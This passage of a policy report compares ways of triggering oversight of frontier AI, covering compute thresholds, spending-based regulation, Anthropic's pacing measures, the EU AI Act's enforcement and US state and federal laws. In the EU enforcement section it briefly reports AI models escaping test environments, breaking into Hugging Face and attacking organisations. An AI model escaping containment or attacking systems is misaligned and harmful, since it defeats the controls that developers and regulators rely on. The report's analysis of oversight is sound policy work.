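A second difficulty is that improvements after pre-training are worth roughly one to two fourfold increases in compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. A developer could make all of that progress without triggering a check that counts only pre-training compute. Anthropic's calendar rule was a sensible response. A statute could also count post-training compute, which has become a larger share of the total.

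Neither answer deals with computation at the time of use. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this computation undermines rules based on training compute, because what a model can do comes to depend on how much its user will pay. A tester who spends $100 on each attempted attack may see only failures, while a government that spends $10,000 per attempt succeeds with the same model. Rules that require testing would have to specify a budget, and a cautious regulator would set it at what a serious attacker could afford. Ord also sees some relief for regulators, because a model that needs a lot of computation for each answer is expensive to run and a developer can run fewer copies of it at once.

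A company can also use this extra computation itself, by letting its best model work for a long time on hard problems and then training the next model on the results. Capability would rise inside the company while the public could still use only an older model.

The compute needed for any given ability also keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10²⁷ FLOP and methods become three times as efficient each year. After a little over two years, a developer could reach the same ability with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and so stay below a threshold set at 10²⁶. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, this would take less than 16 months.

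Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) offer a partial reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better efficiency gives more people access to an existing ability, but it also lets the biggest spenders go further with the same money, so they will usually discover new dangers first. Governments can learn from these developers and prepare before the ability spreads. In the example, they would have less than about two years to do so. This supports treating a compute trigger as a source of warning, since it cannot keep a dangerous ability out of reach permanently.

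Perhaps the most serious problem is that tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, as Anthropic admitted in 2023. Its first policy therefore assumed that someone who stole a model might spend up to 1% of the training cost on drawing out its abilities. The company later replaced this figure with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers.

More frequent checks help less when they miss a dangerous ability for the same reason. If a test misses the ability 30% of the time and the misses are independent, two checks both miss it 9% of the time. But if the testers have not found the right way to prompt the model, the second check will fail too, and the chance that both miss it stays close to 30%.

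Even competent testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research.

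In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A law triggered only when a model failed a test would not yet have applied. A company can act on a forecast, but a regulator that did the same would have to expect a court challenge.

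### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a different trigger, which is how much a company spends on AI research and development. The law would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount, for example a billion dollars a year, and would regulate how they work as a whole. Financial regulators similarly supervise a large bank as an institution, as well as setting rules for its products.

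A spending trigger would solve several of the problems with scaling steps. It would apply whether progress comes from pre-training, post-training or longer computation at the time of use. The duties can cover a model that never leaves the company, as well as the theft of research secrets and the way staff use AI to build more AI. Accountants already measure spending, and it changes more slowly than training methods. An authority would also have a relationship with the company before a dangerous model appeared, so its staff would know whom to call.

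But spending is no better than compute as a direct measure of danger. A large company might spend billions on AI that recommends films, while a small one might cheaply remove a published model's safeguards. A developer might also split itself into several firms or move costs between budgets. Legislators can write rules against this, as they do in tax law, but the law would still not cover a truly small developer with a dangerous model. Once a company is covered, someone still has to decide when it must test a model and what result should make it stop.

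The two approaches can therefore be combined. Spending would determine which companies an authority supervises, and a scaling step or a fixed interval would determine when they must test. A low compute threshold could cover other companies that train unusually large models. Anthropic's policy has moved in the direction Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Its risk reports cover its public models and its riskier internal ones together, and come out on a schedule whether or not there is a new model.

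### The pacing measures of 2026

Checks at fixed steps give people less and less time as AI speeds up AI research, so in 2026 the debate turned to slowing the research itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out proposals for a federal law and the first steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

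Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A new model, rather than a compute threshold, would trigger these duties.

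Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Like the rules for nanomaterials, such a law would need a test for whether a difference is significant. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

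Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It chose 14 days rather than 60 to 90 because of competitive pressure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Fourteen days is enough for quick tests but too short for the outside review in the company's own policy, which gives reviewers 30 days. The wait applies only to research on capabilities. Staff may use the model for other work from the first day, so the wait does not protect against theft or damage to Anthropic's systems.

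Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, which he calls "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break between training runs, and outsiders cannot tell from what the company has published. Other measures are harder to explain this way. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that it is moving more than 100 further technical staff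 to safety and security work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median results from the group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all office work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
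| 60- to 90-day wait, for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The waits add up over several generations of AI models, but researchers lose little each time because they can keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently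 confirm either, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

Critics who want a complete stop find the measures too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more favourable to waiting periods but would make them longer, and would also limit the compute companies can use for AI research. Amodei opposes a stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

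The estimate of two to three days covers only the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic delayed the training run mainly to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned. Six weeks of security work could be quite valuable even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

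## The European Union's AI Act: a presumption of risk at a set amount of compute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already includes a compute trigger. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the authorities and take on extra safety duties. Crossing this threshold creates a legal presumption that the model is among the most capable, which the company can try to rebut. The Act has one fixed threshold, whereas Anthropic's early policy had a series of scaling steps.

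### What the law presumes

The Act defines general-purpose models as those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the criteria used by the European Commission, the EU's executive, include training compute of at least 10²³ FLOP. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Heavier duties apply to a smaller group of models "with systemic risk".

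Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

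The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed level of danger. Suppose the best model of one year can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and three years later every leading model far surpasses it. The old model is as dangerous as before, but it no longer meets the definition. Only the compute presumption still covers it, because the amount of compute used to train it cannot decrease.

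Article 52 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of knowing that it will. Companies plan large training runs and set aside the chips in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, gives this as the reason the two weeks can start before the model meets the condition, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows.

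With the notice, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might have wasted so much compute that the model scores far below the leading models. The European Commission's *Article 52* puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not suspend the duties while officials review the arguments. A provider that gives notice before training has no test results and can offer only forecasts, which are often unreliable for particular abilities.

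The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and test results. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

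Another criterion is reach, which Röttger, Hovy and colleagues studied for the Commission in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach affects how much harm a model can do, but officials can measure it only after release.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the provider of a model in the group four further duties. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers. The article does not require the provider to ask for permission.

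### Counting the compute

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. Providers have to count the compute used for pre-training, post-training and generating synthetic training text, but not the compute that customers later use. They can estimate the total from the chips used or the size of the model, with an error of up to 30%.

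Suppose a company plans a model called Heron. It will run 10,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves 40% of that:

10,000 × 5.2 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method is the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The company expects to use another 0.5 × 10²⁵ on artificial text and post-training, for a total of about 2.6 × 10²⁵, so it has to notify.

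Another company that later modifies Heron becomes the provider of the modified model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines' test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original model. A third is about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Heron and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model the size of Grok 4. The second figure is nearly 17 times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model carries systemic risk. Someone who strips the safeguards from a published model needs a tiny fraction of either figure, so this test will almost never make that person a provider.

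If Heron's own developer keeps training it after release, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, so the developer doesn't have to submit a new notice. That could matter a lot, given how much Mythos Preview improved between versions.

### From plan to release

Article 55 is brief, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Providers can use its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

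If Heron's developer has signed, its duties fall due as follows:

| Date | Event | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | It fixes the training plan | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 15 March | Notice is due | Attach any arguments against the presumption |
| 1 April | Pre-training begins | Run quick tests at points it has chosen itself |
| 12 April | Four weeks after the notice | Have a safety framework ready, and send it to the Commission within five working days |
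| 29 April | Pre-training passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing new, since it has already given notice |
| 15 June | Staff begin to use Heron | No report specifically for this step |
| 1 September | Heron goes on sale in the EU | Finish a full risk assessment and submit a model report |
| 1 March | Six months after release | Update the report, if Heron is still among its most capable models |

In its safety framework, the company describes how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It divides each risk into tiers, preferably defined by what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now. The company must examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

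The Code lets the company decide when to run the quick tests. The company can tie them to compute, time or stages of development, so a fourfold scaling step between tests would be acceptable, but a much larger one might be too.

The full assessment before release is more demanding. The company has to test the model thoroughly, normally with independent outside evaluators, and allow a safety margin when it judges the results. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it has promised not to go ahead with an unacceptable risk until it has reduced it. Its model report is due by the day of release, but it can submit the full report up to 15 working days later if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim one.

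After release, the company must watch how people use Heron and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model. If the company changes Heron in a way that undermines its earlier conclusion about the risk, it must update the report before customers get the new version. This partly makes up for the missing second notice.

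### Changing the number

Recital 111 calls 10²⁵ FLOP an "initial threshold", and Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which alters part of a law without a new vote on the whole. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Frontier training compute grows about 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six, so even this faster procedure is fairly slow for AI.

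The Commission had not used the power by 27 July 2026, the date of its online version of Article 51, and there is no sign of a formal proposal since. It has had external experts study the question, and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published their six reports on classifying models, one of them on compute thresholds.

The article does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as with any compute threshold. But there is also a reason to raise it, because the presumption should cover only the most advanced models, and those use more compute every year. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to keep up with such models, older ones would fall outside the presumption even if they could still do serious harm.

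The same power lets the Commission add benchmarks. This could be more useful than a new compute figure, because the Commission could replace a hacking test once models were scoring near its maximum.

It is hard to find out how many models the threshold covers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) referred to "a handful of companies". Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models while respecting trade secrets. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, reported that Epoch AI's database had 12 notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026. That is probably too low, because Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025, though many of its figures were rough estimates.

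The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the threshold and the notification procedure unchanged but postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. It also extended the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to products that a company builds on its own model. The preamble states that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

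### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

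These are strong powers for a small office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. It can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which could help bring to light dangers that only a company's employees have seen.

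According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

The first hard case concerns two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

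*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

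The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that both incidents fall outside it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a product and fits an escape poorly.

There are also good arguments for the Commission. Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's "development". The Act's preamble exempts some models that companies use only internally, but not models with systemic risk. And the notification rule would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until it went on sale. People who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Stanciuc summarises, said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

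If the lawyers are right, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without breaking the Act's safety rules, as long as it had reported the compute figure.

### An abrupt risk under the Act

Suppose Heron becomes able to write working exploits at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, which it reaches on 28 May. By then the AI Office has had the notice for more than ten weeks. But the notice contains little beyond a compute figure, and neither the Act nor the Code requires a hacking test that day.

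The company's testers discover the ability in early June. Staff begin to use Heron on 15 June, and the report describing its hacking skills is due on 1 September, when the first customers get access. For eleven weeks the company may know about the danger while the AI Office does not. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement.

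The AI Office could close the gap by asking for test results in June, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that gives it false or incomplete information. But officials need a reason to ask about this model rather than another. The best clue is probably the forecast in the company's safety framework. If the company wrote in April that it expected its next model to reach a higher tier for hacking, officials could request the results as soon as training ended. If nobody at the company expected the jump, the forecast would give officials false reassurance.

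Even a complete report does not delay the release, because the Act has no waiting period like the 30 days before an American drug trial. If officials found an unacceptable risk on 1 September, they would have to act against a model already in use. Acting then may still work for a model on the company's own computers, but not for one whose parameters the company has published.

A danger that appears below the threshold would get even less attention. If a better training method produced the same hacking ability with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the presumption would not apply. The provider would have to notify the Commission only if the model's general capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. Otherwise the Commission would have to find and designate the model on its own, most likely after somebody had noticed what it could do.

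### Too weak, or arbitrary

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026) summarises their letter, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The organisations want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, and to use its full range of sanctions, up to removing a model from the market.

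The point about self-declaration is convincing. A company estimates its own compute, chooses when to run the quick tests, defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators offer some protection, but the company normally selects them. JCO's licence in Tokaimura also depended on a procedure that nobody from the government went to check.

Some people want to go further and require a licence. Officials would then have to approve a model before training or release, but they still lack a test that could establish that a model is safe. A waiting period would demand less of them. If providers had to submit the model report 30 days before release, and a shorter version before wide internal use, officials would at least see the evidence while they could still prevent harm. This would delay each model by some weeks, and 36 people might not be able to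 review the reports in time.

Other critics object to the number itself. Sara Hooker argues that governments chose their compute thresholds without good scientific support. Her criticism applies here, because nobody has identified a danger that begins at 10²⁵ FLOP. American lawmakers have mostly chosen a figure ten times as high. The error allowed in compute estimates also makes it unclear which models cross the threshold. If a company estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, it has used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and must give notice, but it has no reason to think so.

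The threshold also covers smaller firms than it once did. At a dollar an hour per Nvidia A100 chip, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million if the chips run at 40% of full speed. A medium-sized firm can afford that, and may then have to pay for outside evaluators and protection against skilled thieves even though its model is years behind the leading ones. The firm can try to rebut the presumption, but the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should seldom agree.

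The defence of the threshold is that a presumption does not need to be exact. A model just above the line faces tests and paperwork, not a ban, and officials can designate a dangerous model below it. That is enough for a first filter, but it is a weak reason to keep the figure unchanged once every leading model is far above it. Adding a hacking or biology benchmark by delegated act would help officials tell those models apart and would give a firm with a large but mediocre model concrete evidence to cite when it asks for an exemption.

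## United States law: from reporting compute to testing capability

The first federal rule for frontier AI models used training compute as its trigger, as the European Union's does, but set the threshold ten times as high. The rule lasted less than 15 months. Three states have since passed laws with much the same trigger. The federal government has instead begun to test what models can do, though it has not made the tests compulsory.

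### Reports on large training runs, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, its protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

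No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order, so the general threshold was meant for the next generation of models. Because the reporting duty covered planned training, officials could have learned of a large run months before anyone used the model. But developers did not have to wait after notifying the government, and the order gave Commerce no power to stop a run.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the new administration also shifted its focus from AI safety to security and turned the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A reporting duty created by executive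 order is quick to set up, but the next president can end it in a day. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, at about five times the revoked order's compute threshold, no US law required the company to disclose how much compute it had used.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature had tried to go much further in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test a model before release, build in a way to shut it down and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the bill would have required audits, created a regulatory board and banned the deployment of some models.

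As computation became cheaper, a training run could have met the bill's compute condition but not its cost condition. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million and the price of computation falls by 60%, the same run would cost $88 million and the bill would no longer apply, although the model would be just as capable.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes similar criticism. The objection about smaller models is a reason to add a second trigger for them, but the veto left California with no rule for models of any size.

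### Three state laws

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026) describes it in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the resulting law into practice. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials then check the companies' claims. This approach addresses the evidence dilemma, since a first law can produce the evidence lawmakers need to write a better second one.

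Newsom signed that law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act a few months later, and Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the definitions in the three laws are nearly identical.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
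| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Nearly identical definitions |
| Documents | A published safety framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Internal use | A summary of catastrophic risks to the state, normally every three months | Similar | Similar |
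| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, and to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A separate maximum for later violations |
| Changes to definitions | By the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | By the legislature; a state agency can make some rules | By the legislature; no agency has explicit power to make rules |

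A company explains in its safety framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it tests for this, and what it does about the risk. California's law lets the company weaken the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026, without breaking the law.

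**Internal use.** California's law covers models before their release. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a company's framework must address reviewing risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summary is due on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the company discovers between filings. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the public announcement. A company that files every three months, on dates unrelated to its training runs, has a 46% chance of filing during a period of that length.

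Even a well-timed summary might not have mentioned the danger. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The main danger from Mythos Preview, a criminal directing it to write exploits, fits none of these descriptions well.

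California's law also leaves a gap for companies without customers. A developer that raises billions from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it does not have to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal use. As long as it does not release its models, its only reporting duty is to tell the state about certain incidents.

**Audits.** Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor sees unredacted documents and judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. The audit does not assess whether the framework is any good, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

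The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks the problem is that Illinois lacks the staff and expertise to run a technical audit programme for companies in other states, not that the law is badly drafted.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he writes that compulsory disclosure holds developers to their own safety commitments. Stanford Law School's analysis, however, concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", without proof that the precautions work.

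The first months in California give some support to the second view. Bullock reports that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. However, officials elsewhere can now compare that document with the fuller ones from xAI's competitors, which they could not have done if publishing had been voluntary.

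The three laws may in practice apply nationwide. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same pattern, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge the laws under Executive Order 14365, Trump's earlier order against state AI laws.

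### The order of June 2026: a hacking test as the trigger

Mythos Preview changed the federal government's position within weeks. Bullock writes that the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks, but after April senior officials considered compulsory licences modelled on drug approval. Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

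The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to choose the result at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models have reached that result. The order does not mention compute.

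A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and the two can choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release AI models.

This trigger measures the danger much more directly than a compute threshold does. If a better training method made a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP skilled at hacking, the model would fall outside the European presumption and all three state laws, but the NSA could still designate it. Officials can also replace a test without legislative approval once models score near its maximum.

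Secrecy makes a good score more convincing, because developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen. But outsiders cannot judge whether the officials have chosen a sensible threshold, and a developer cannot work out in advance whether its next model will reach it. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

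Unlike a compute trigger, a capability trigger also requires someone to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The order doesn't require anyone to submit a model, so a developer that never asks may never find out that its model qualifies. Congress could solve this by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, and requiring every developer that uses more than a certain amount to submit its model for testing.

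The 30 days are more useful than they first appear, because they end when partners get access, which may be well before the public does. Suppose Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 17 March, three weeks before the announcement. With the full 30 days, the government would have started testing an unfinished version on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff began to use the model widely. But "up to 30 days" lets a developer give only one day, and the order sets no period for a model that never leaves the company.

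The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that they had finalised it in August but not published it. A developer outside the discussions therefore could not read the terms it was supposed to accept.

It is unclear how voluntary the system is. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. He says the government, apparently caught by surprise, improvised with powers not designed for AI, and Anthropic had no proper procedure for defending itself. The order's sentence about licences did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under that part of the order.

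Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form but notes how much permanent machinery it creates. In August, ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, went further and wrote that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If so, developers face something like a licence without published standards, deadlines or a right of appeal. The FDA is slow to approve drugs, but companies know what evidence they have to provide.

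### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to replace this improvised approach with a statute. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the harm from this clause outweighed the benefits of the rest. On 23 July 2026 they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925).

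The bill uses compute to decide whether a developer is covered at all, and then money to decide how heavy its duties are:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A public report on each new model by the day of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
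| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with a report at least every six months |

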